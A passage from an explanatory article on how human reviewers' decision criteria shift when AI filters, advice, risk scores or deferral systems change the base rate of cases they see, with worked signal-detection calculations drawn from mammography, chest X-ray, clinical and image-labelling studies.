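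Errors also had different consequences in the study and in the clinic. In screening, a false alarm sends a healthy woman for more tests, but in the study it harmed nobody. Radiologists who ignored the base rate would have made the same shift if a false alarm, relative to a miss, had seemed to them about one thirteenth as bad in the study as in the clinic. Their view may not have changed that much, since misses in the study were harmless too, but the study can't separate this explanation from a response to the base rate.

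The study is still a better test of the criterion than most data from working clinics, because the researchers enriched the set by random sampling, not with a filter. The loss of easy negatives therefore cannot explain the result, and the independent-filter formula applies.

If the original criterion was the best one for a base rate of 0.5%, a miss was as bad as about 21 false alarms. With that weighting, a d′ of 1.33 and cancer in half of the exams, the best criterion would be −2.28, and radiologists who made the full shift would have recalled about 95% of the healthy women. A radiologist who stops well short of that may be unwilling to recall almost everyone.

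### Why the radiologists became more lenient

People classifying deferred galaxies without feedback moved their criterion in the wrong direction, but the radiologists moved theirs in the right direction, even though they weren't told the base rate either. The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed how many exams showed cancer and subconsciously became more willing to recall patients.

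The radiologists had ample evidence that cancers were common in the set. Of the 379 cancers, 170 were invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres, and a radiologist who normally finds a few cancers in a thousand exams would soon have seen several. At a d′ between 1.3 and 2, an ideal learner deciding whether the base rate was 0.5% or 50% would need only about 5 to 12 exams, on average, before the evidence favoured 50% by 20 to 1. The same kind of learner needed 110 cases to detect the strong filter in the main example. The radiologists may also have expected a research set to contain many cancers before they saw the first image.

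Unlike the galaxy participants, they also had a firm standard of comparison, because they knew from long experience what a typical series of mammograms looks like.

Expecting about half of the answers to be positive could explain the galaxy participants' mistake, but it would have helped the radiologists. They started from a criterion suited to very rare cancers, and half of the women in the set had cancer, so this expectation would have made them more lenient, which was correct here. They recalled 57% of the women, not far from half.

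The result is evidence against the idea that reviewers always try to keep their rate of positive calls steady. To keep recalling about 2% of women, as in ordinary screening, radiologists would have had to become much stricter.

Radiologists would find it harder to adjust in a real queue. If a filter raised the base rate to 7%, cancers would still be uncommon, so radiologists would notice the change more slowly. Those who expected a balanced set would become too lenient.

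### AI advice moved the criterion back

When the radiologists had AI advice, c rose from −0.22 to 0.20, and ln β recovered about a quarter of its earlier fall. The researchers had set the program's threshold for a positive result to match the false-alarm rate of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so the program was strict for a set in which half of the women had cancer. They interpret the change as a sign that the advice pulled the radiologists towards the program's criterion.

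When the advice changed a reader's decision, the change was almost always from positive to negative. One reader made 66 changes in that direction and 2 in the other, and another made 102 and 4. Most of these changes were to exams the readers had rated in the middle of a five-point scale of suspicion. About two thirds of the changes to negative in that group were correct.

Part of this was a sensible use of new evidence, since d′ also rose. Compared with the reading without AI, the team recalled 71 fewer healthy women but also 23 fewer women with cancer. It avoided about three false alarms for each additional miss, which is a net loss if a miss is as bad as 21 false alarms. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate changed by the same amounts in a queue with 7% cancers, the team would avoid about 40 false alarms for each additional miss, and the advice would be worth having.

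All the readings with AI came after the readings without it, so practice or memory could have contributed to any difference between them. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds, but either the AI's advice or familiarity with the task might explain the drop.

### A halved worklist that nobody read

A study of chest X-rays simulated a filter instead of testing one directly. It used images from 1,964 outpatients, of which 236 (12%) were positive. Readers interpreted the X-rays both with and without a program that detects nine kinds of abnormality, in random order. To simulate the filter, the researchers then ranked the images by the program's score, counted the lower half as negative, and used the readers' AI-assisted decisions for the rest.

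When readers read everything without AI, the hit rate was 82.6% and the false-alarm rate was 13.3%. With the simulated filter, the rates were 83.5% and 9.6%. This raises c from 0.09 to 0.17, but the filtered rates combine the readers' decisions with the program's, so the rise does not measure a change in the readers' criterion. It also does not measure how readers respond to a filtered queue, because they read the full queue and the researchers removed half of the decisions afterward.

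In a real halved worklist, the base rate would have been between 20% and 24%. If the program's evidence were independent of the readers', the best criterion at d′ = 2 would be 0.3 to 0.4 lower than for the full list. A reader who lowered the criterion by 0.3 would make about 240 false alarms, compared with 166 in the simulation and 230 for readers without AI. The reader would get more hits but lose the entire gain in specificity (the share of negatives that readers correctly call negative).

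Readers and the program look at the same images, so the best shift is probably smaller. Still, the example shows that simulating a filter with old decisions can mislead, because people may not judge the remaining cases as they did before.

### When a model withholds its prediction

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested a similar assumption. Designers often assume that when an AI system declines to give a prediction, doctors decide as they would have without the system. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem that can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. Each of these three conditions has its own standard treatment.

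Each clinician judged nine of 45 cases based on real patients. The first three came without AI. For the other six, one group saw a prediction for every condition, right or wrong. For the second group, the system withheld all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

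The next table covers the decisions for which the system's prediction was withheld or would have been withheld. Treating a patient counts as a positive call. d′ and c are calculated from the average error rates.

| What clinicians saw | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 40% | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Mostly wrong predictions | 41% | 55% | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| A message that the model deferred | 42% | 41% | 0.43 | 0.01 |

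Withholding the predictions prevented the extra false alarms but not the extra misses. The clinicians' decisions became less accurate as well as slightly stricter. At a d′ of 0.75, a stricter criterion alone would have lowered false alarms from 40% to about 29% by the time misses reached 42%, but false alarms stayed the same. The estimates are rough because the confidence interval for the false-alarm rate without AI runs from 18% to 67%.

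Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. Conditions with a prediction may also have come to mind more easily and seemed like better explanations. In an exploratory comparison, the miss rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, but by 2 points among those who had. Those with experience were also more often physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

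The study shows that telling people a case has been deferred can change their decisions. Reviewers who know that a filter has left them the difficult cases may react to that knowledge before they learn anything about the base rate. The study doesn't show whether the clinicians should have become stricter or more lenient, because it did not vary the base rate and they did not know how often a deferred condition was present.

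### Breast screening sorted by risk

In the Swedish screening trial MASAI, the designers wanted the AI system to shift radiologists' decision criteria. The system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see. One radiologist read exams with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they expected radiologists who knew the cancer rate to raise fewer false alarms among low-risk exams and miss fewer cancers among high-risk ones.

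Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the system flagged roughly the top 1% of exams by score as extra high risk.

| AI risk score | Exams | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Recalls among women without a detected cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 0.2 | 0.9% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 4.7 | 2.8% | 17% | 2.4% |
| 10, not extra high | 2,385 | 30 | 9.5% | 32% | 6.7% |
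| Extra high | 490 | 278 | 39% | 72% | 15% |

The false-alarm rate in the last column rises about 18-fold from the lowest score group to the highest. Radiologists may have become more lenient when they saw a high score, but the rate could also rise with no change in their criterion, because healthy breasts with a high score probably look more suspicious to radiologists too. The earlier example of a filter that uses the reviewer's own evidence produced a similar rise with no change in behaviour. Recalls for reported symptoms, about a quarter of all recalls at scores 1 to 9, further complicate the comparison.

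Another complication is that the researchers told radiologists to recall extra-high-risk exams unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The radiologists still recalled only 39% of these exams, so they kept judging the images for themselves.

To separate a criterion shift from a difference in the images, researchers would need to compare exams with the same AI score, some that radiologists read with the score and some that they read without it. MASAI does not yet allow this, because the AI system never scored the exams in the comparison group. Lång and colleagues planned to store the mammograms for later analysis, so researchers could still score them. Even then, the effect of seeing the score would be mixed with the effects of the instructions, the change from double to single reading, and the marks that the system placed on suspicious areas.

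Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists in the full trial, which had about 53,000 women in each group, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. False positives were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. The same radiologists read exams from both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group, so differences between readers are unlikely to explain the results.

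If all the radiologists had become more lenient, both numbers should have risen. The designers' plan could still have worked, because a stricter criterion for low-risk exams and a more lenient one for high-risk exams can produce more hits at the same overall false-alarm rate. The pooled results would then show a higher d′ even if only c changed within each group. The marks on suspicious areas could have had the same effect by helping radiologists see more, and the trial's data can't separate the two explanations.

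*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results, which include cancers that appeared between screening rounds. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the hit rate was significantly higher with AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Unlike the earlier results, these measures include missed cancers, but they still describe the whole procedure rather than the radiologists' criterion in each risk group.

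### The same AI label in two groups

A German study comes closer to the missing comparison, because the AI system classified the exams in both groups. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The system labelled exams "normal" if they looked clearly harmless, and raised an alert when a radiologist was about to pass a highly suspicious one. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the software that displayed this support. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software.

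| AI classification | Group | Exams | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls among women without a detected cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | AI | 154,891 | 1.2% | 0.13 | 1.2% |
| Normal | Comparison | 107,164 | 1.1% | 0.23 | 1.1% |
| Not normal | AI | 105,848 | 9.2% | 15.7 | 7.7% |
| Not normal | Comparison | 93,915 | 7.0% | 12.5 | 5.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more women whose exams carried the "normal" label, whereas a stricter criterion would have led them to recall fewer. Among the other exams, they found more cancers and raised more false alarms, which would fit a more lenient criterion.

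Neither comparison is reliable, because the radiologists chose which group each exam went into. Some could see the label in their worklist, read the "normal" exams with the AI software and read the rest in their usual program, so readers in the comparison group sometimes knew the label. Readers who liked the software may also have recalled more women to begin with. The overall recall rate was higher with AI before adjustment (44.5 per 1,000 women, against 38.4 without), but slightly lower after Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI classification and the pair of readers (37.4 against 38.3). The figures in the table are not adjusted in this way, so they are compatible with a criterion shift but can't establish one.

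Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared women screened in Denmark before and after an AI system was introduced (*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*). Detected cancers rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 22.6% to 33.6%.

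Detections rose while false alarms fell, which a single shift in the criterion would not produce. Possible explanations include better evidence from the AI system, different criteria for different risk groups, and differences between the women screened in the two periods, but the overall totals cannot distinguish among them.

### Alerts for blood clots

Some filters change the order of a queue without removing any cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a program that checks CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. When it detects one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist an orange alert. The study covered 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in one hospital system.

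Radiologists rejected 30% of the program's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Throughout, they disagreed with only 2% to 3% of its negative results.

Radiologists may have become more lenient about scans with an alert, perhaps because they learned how often the alerts were right. They do not seem to have become more lenient overall, because they would then have reported clots in more of the scans that the program marked negative. But Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured agreement with the program, not accuracy. Radiologists could equally have rejected fewer alerts because they had begun to defer to the program, or because it was producing fewer false alerts. Without an independent record of which patients had clots, nobody can calculate the radiologists' hit rate, false-alarm rate or criterion.

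### Bags that a machine has already checked

Airport baggage systems also work as filters if a machine clears most bags and an operator looks at images of the rest. The baggage experiments described earlier did not use a machine to select the bags, so they do not show how operators respond to machine clearance.

An operator could find such a filter hard to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that one bag in a million contains a bomb, and that the machine passes 95% of those bags and 20% of the harmless ones to the operator. The odds of a bomb rise 4.75-fold, which calls for a criterion shift of −0.78 at d′ = 2 if the machine and the operator use independent evidence. But only about one in 210,000 of the bags the operator sees contains a bomb. An operator could work for years without seeing one, and so could not learn from real bombs that the machine had made them nearly five times as common.

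## What brings reviewers closer to the best criterion

Reviewers who almost never see a confirmed positive can still practise on cases whose answers the organisation already knows. Many attempts to improve reviewers' criteria use such cases. Most of these attempts make reviewers more willing to call a case positive, because researchers have usually treated misses as the problem. But this shift is an improvement only if the base rate and the relative harm of misses and false alarms justify it. To check this, an organisation can divide the number of extra false alarms by the number of misses avoided. If the result is 3, the shift is worthwhile only when a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

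### Known cases with feedback

Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. The users looked for blast cells. One third of the images were known cases, and users learned the correct answer after each one. The other two thirds represented an organisation's real work, and users got no feedback on them. Blast cells made up 20% of these unlabelled images for all users, but 20% of the known cases for some users and 50% for others. About half of each group answered yes or no, and the rest gave a probability.

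When 20% of the known cases were positive, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the blast cells among the unlabelled images and made false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When half of the known cases were positive, misses fell, false alarms rose, and the two error rates became much more similar.

At the middle of the reported ranges, d′ is about 1.5 and c about 0.42. If balanced feedback made the miss and false-alarm rates equal without changing d′, both would be about 23%. Per 1,000 unlabelled images, misses would fall from 75 to 46 and false alarms would rise from 100 to 185, or about three extra false alarms for each miss avoided. Balanced feedback would increase total errors but would be worthwhile if a miss were as bad as four false alarms.

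The users had good reason to become more lenient, because prizes of up to $30 depended only on performance on the known cases. The best criterion for winning was therefore the one that suited those cases. Balanced feedback also raised the share of blast cells among all the images from 20% to 30%, which may have helped make users more lenient.

An organisation can use the same incentive to choose its mix of known cases. A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible on those cases will use the best criterion for the real queue if

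odds of a positive among known cases = (cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm) × odds of a positive in the queue

In the main example, where a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, about 34% of the known cases should be positive before filtering. After the strong filter raises the base rate to 8.8%, about 83% should be. These percentages apply if reviewers fully adjust to the known cases, and Epping and colleagues tested only 20% and 50%. The known cases should also be ones the filter would have passed, since reviewers would learn little from easy negatives about the cases they see.

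A practice set with so many positives gives a misleading picture of a reviewer's accuracy in the queue, so Epping and colleagues recommend monitoring accuracy with a separate set that has the real base rate. They also found that neural networks missed more blast cells when trained on labels from people with 20% feedback. An organisation that trains its next filter on reviewers' decisions may pass their criterion on to the filter.

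### Short bursts of practice

Reviewers can also see known cases in a separate practice session. In 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing searchers' answers and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one method helped searchers detect rare targets. It placed short bursts of search with many targets and feedback between longer blocks with few targets and no feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

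Caruso and colleagues explain that people used the bursts to estimate how common targets were, because they got feedback only then. They then carried the more lenient criterion into the next block. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport screeners, who also kept part of their improvement after a set with many banned objects, although practice may have helped too.

Whether a burst helps depends on what the filter has done. Suppose a burst makes a reviewer's criterion 0.3 more lenient. In the main example, this would reduce the loss per 1,000 cases from about 1,200 units to 875 for a reviewer who had ignored the strong filter. In the example where the filter removes apparent positives, a reviewer who had ignored it would already be too lenient. The burst would raise that reviewer's loss from about 470 to 570, so they would need practice with fewer positives instead.

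Organisations can also hide known positives in the ordinary queue. This adds a lot of work when positives are rare, since raising their share from 1% to 10% takes about 100 known positives for every 1,000 real cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such cases did not improve detection over double screening, in which two people check each case.

### False reports of misses

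In *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, Schwark and colleagues made searchers believe they had missed more targets than they had. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), the feedback was false on 20% of the displays without a target. In a queue with 1% positives, false feedback at that rate would make about 21% of cases seem positive.

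Schwark and colleagues combined false feedback with a points scheme, so Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota tested false feedback without one. Sixty people with no medical training searched 500 mammograms for cancer, which was present in 4% of them. After each block, one group read that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. A second group read that they were missing only about 17%, and a third got no feedback.

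The criticised group missed fewer cancers and made more false alarms than the other two groups. Their criterion became more lenient, while d′ did not change reliably. They also took longer to decide that an image contained no cancer. Praise had no reliable effect on errors. The criticised group rated their own effort and motivation lowest, and the praised group rated theirs highest.

In a second experiment, 20 people read that they were making too many misses and too many false alarms. Compared with a group that got no feedback, they made more false alarms and did not reliably reduce their misses. Moving the criterion can't reduce both errors at once, so they could have reduced both only with better evidence or a more thorough search.

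In a workplace, false feedback would mean lying to staff about their performance. A hospital, for example, could end up telling a radiologist that they had missed a cancer that never existed. Reviewers who discovered this might stop believing accurate feedback too. Even if they never found out, they would learn a false base rate and have to unlearn it whenever the organisation changed the filter.

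An honest message can also reduce misses. In a text given to 20 people, Kunar and colleagues stressed the harm of wrong diagnoses and said that careful searching might help save lives. Another 20 read neutral facts about breast screening. The first group used a more lenient criterion and missed fewer cancers, with no reliable difference in false alarms. The groups were too small to rule out a modest increase in false alarms, but the message cost almost nothing.

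Reviewers can also learn from rewards how much each error matters. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, but that target frequency had a stronger effect than rewards when the two conflicted. This fits the earlier finding that people respond less to payoffs than to base rates, so paying reviewers more for hits may only partly correct a criterion that is too strict.

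### Computer prompts

Software can also mark suspicious areas in an image. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) tested such prompts with 24 people who looked for one type of cancer. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60% of the images that had one, marked the wrong place in 20% and was absent in 20%. A box also appeared on 24% of the images without cancer. Participants knew that the boxes could be wrong.

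| What the software marked | Misses when 50% of images had cancer | Misses when 2% had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Another area | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Nothing | 1.7% | 25.8% |

At the low base rate, people missed about 11.5% of all cancers. In a separate experiment with similar images and no prompts, 24 other people missed 10.2%, so the prompts probably did not reduce misses overall.

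Images that the software had not marked with a box were less likely to contain cancer. At the low base rate, 0.53% of them had cancer, compared with 6.4% of the images with a box. People should therefore have required stronger evidence before reporting cancer in an image without a box, and doing so would have made them miss more of the unmarked cancers. Kunar and colleagues attribute those misses to overreliance on the software.

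Their average error rates on these images imply a d′ of about 2.7 and a criterion of about 0.70. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion is 1.93. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the best criterion is 0.49, so people were only slightly too strict. People can therefore respond sensibly to the prompts and still miss many unmarked cancers.

Prompts had a different effect when people had to look for eight different masses. Of the images, 4% contained a mass, and half of the masses were cancers. Without prompts, 24 people missed 20% of the cancers and made false alarms on 13% of the images without a mass. With prompts, another 24 people missed about 10% of the cancers but made false alarms on about 36% of the images without a mass. That is roughly 110 extra false alarms for each additional cancer found, which is a poor trade unless missing a cancer is extraordinarily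 harmful. The estimate is very rough because false-alarm rates varied widely between people and the groups may have differed before they saw any prompts.

### A base rate for each risk band

Software that scores cases can sort them into risk bands. The organisation could then tell reviewers how common positives are in each band. Suppose that d′ = 2, a miss is still as bad as 50 false alarms, and a score from an independent source splits the main example's filtered queue as follows.

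| Part of the queue | Cases | Positives | Base rate | Best criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole queue | 1,085 | 95 | 8.8% | −0.78 |
| High-risk band | 200 | 60 | 30% | −1.53 |
| Low-risk band | 885 | 35 | 4.0% | −0.36 |

A reviewer who used −0.78 for every case would lose about 590 units over the whole queue. Using the best criterion for each band would reduce the loss to about 490, and moving only halfway from −0.78 to each of those criteria would reduce it to about 510. The bands are therefore useful even if reviewers adjust their criterion less than they should.

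Reviewers should probably work through one band at a time, because announcing a rate for a whole block affected misses more clearly than showing a symbol before each search.

The organisation should also tell reviewers how bad each error is, because reviewers who know only that positives are rare may become too strict for screening. In the main example, it could tell them: "Positives make up 4% of this band. Call a case positive if you think it has at least a 2% chance of being positive."

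When the software has scored the same image reviewers see, giving them the raw rate of positive cases in each score band can lead them to count the shared evidence twice. To prevent this, the organisation could have reviewers rate past cases without seeing the scores, then tell them how often cases with a given rating were positive in each band.

### Correcting reviewers' probabilities

An organisation can also correct reviewers' answers after they give them. Epping and colleagues did this with the users who gave probabilities. The app scored their answers on known cases with a rule that rewards honest probabilities. The researchers then fitted the linear-in-log-odds formula to each person's answers on those cases. This formula can stretch or compress all of a person's answers and shift them up or down.

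They applied this correction to the answers on unlabelled images and counted every result above 50% as a blast cell. When 20% of the known cases were positive, correcting each person's answers individually raised the miss rate from 35–40% to almost 60% and lowered the false alarm rate to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that the correction can be unstable and go too far when each person sees few known cases. Someone who judged the minimum of 200 images would have seen only about 13 known blast cells.

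But even a perfect correction would have produced a similar result. If 20% of cells are blasts, a calibrated probability exceeds 50% only when the evidence favors a blast by more than four to one. At the users' d′ of about 1.5, the criterion with the fewest errors misses about 58% of blast cells and raises false alarms on about 5% of the other cells. Individual recalibration therefore moved people close to the best criterion when both kinds of error are equally bad. The rise in misses is a failure only if misses matter more than false alarms, and in that case the cutoff should be below 50%.

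The researchers also averaged nine people's corrected probabilities for each image. At the 50% cutoff, the averages missed about 55% of the blast cells. In one example dataset, roughly three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% showed blast cells, so those averages were far too low.

Averages are too low because they don't add up the evidence that several people each have for the same answer. When the base rate is 20%, a person who judges the probability of a blast cell to be 40% has seen evidence for one. If three people independently reach 40%, their combined evidence implies a probability of about 83%, but their average is still 40%.

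Epping and colleagues therefore refitted the formula to the group averages for the known cases. This crowd recalibration reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The next table applies the results to 1,000 unlabelled images, 200 of which show blast cells. For the uncorrected answers, it uses the middle of the reported ranges.

| Answers used | Misses | False alarms | Loss if both errors cost 1 | Loss if a miss costs 4 |
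|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 75 | 100 | 175 | 400 |
| One person, recalibrated | 116 | 24 | 140 | 488 |
| Average of nine, recalibrated individually and as a crowd | 18 | 24 | 42 | 96 |

Crowd recalibration improves the combined answers under either set of costs. But it needs nine judgements per image, so much of the gain comes from extra labour. Even without recalibration, averaging probabilities produced far fewer misses than counting yes-or-no votes, because a vote doesn't record how doubtful a person was.

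### Cutoffs set by the organisation

If reviewers give graded ratings, the organisation can choose the cutoff itself without reviewers having to do anything differently. It uses cases with known answers to convert the ratings into probabilities, then calls a case positive when its probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, and is 20% if a miss is as bad as four false alarms. With perfectly calibrated answers at a d′ of about 1.5, that cutoff would reduce a single recalibrated user's miss rate from nearly 60% to about 23%, with a false alarm rate of about 23%.

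This approach needs ratings that still rank cases well when the base rate changes. Kunar and colleagues (2017) cite a study by Gur and colleagues (2003) in which the frequency of chest abnormalities had little effect on the area under the ROC curve. That area measures how well ratings rank positive cases above negative ones across all cutoffs, so readers' ratings may remain informative even when their criterion moves.

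The known cases can contain more positives than the queue, which makes the conversion more precise when positives are rare. The organisation then has to adjust for the difference:

log odds in the queue = log odds from the known cases − ln(odds of a positive among known cases / odds of a positive in the queue)

A rating that means a 50% chance that a case is positive in a balanced set means a 20% chance in a queue where 20% of cases are positive. If the organisation installs a new filter that uses independent evidence, it only has to add ln L to the log odds. If the filter and the reviewer use some of the same evidence, the organisation needs cases that have passed through the new filter and whose true status is known.

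Central cutoffs have three weaknesses. Reviewers may rate the same case differently when the cases around it change, as people did with the blue dots, so the organisation has to keep checking ratings against known cases. A cutoff of 2% also requires reviewers to distinguish between very small probabilities, and no cutoff can separate cases rated zero. Finally, changing the cutoff cannot catch a tumour that a reviewer never looked at because they stopped searching too soon.

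### Filters that respond to the reviewer

A filter could also adjust which cases it passes on as a reviewer's performance changes, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) propose in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. One version of their system learns a separate deferral rule for each point in a sequence of cases. Another uses a neural network whose inputs include whether the expert's recent answers were correct.

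The researchers tested the system on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and tweets, using simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time. For the X-rays, they based the changes on a study of radiologists' fatigue and exaggerated them to make the methods easier to compare. In one set of X-ray tests, the average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.792 with a standard deferral system to 0.836 with the neural network. The system also helped when they replayed three real annotators' answers to photographs, though the gain for one annotator was too small to be reliable.

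In the experiments, the simulated expert's accuracy depends only on the point in the sequence, not on the base rate of the cases the system sends. With a real reviewer, a change in the deferral rule could alter that base rate, which could move the reviewer's criterion and change their accuracy again.

If the system tracks only whether answers are correct, it could even send fewer cases to a reviewer whose decisions have improved. In the main example, a reviewer who moves to the best criterion does much less harm than one who ignores the strong filter, but is right less often, which the system could register as a decline. To avoid this, it would have to track misses and false alarms separately, weigh each by the harm it does, and predict how both would change with the mix of cases it sends.
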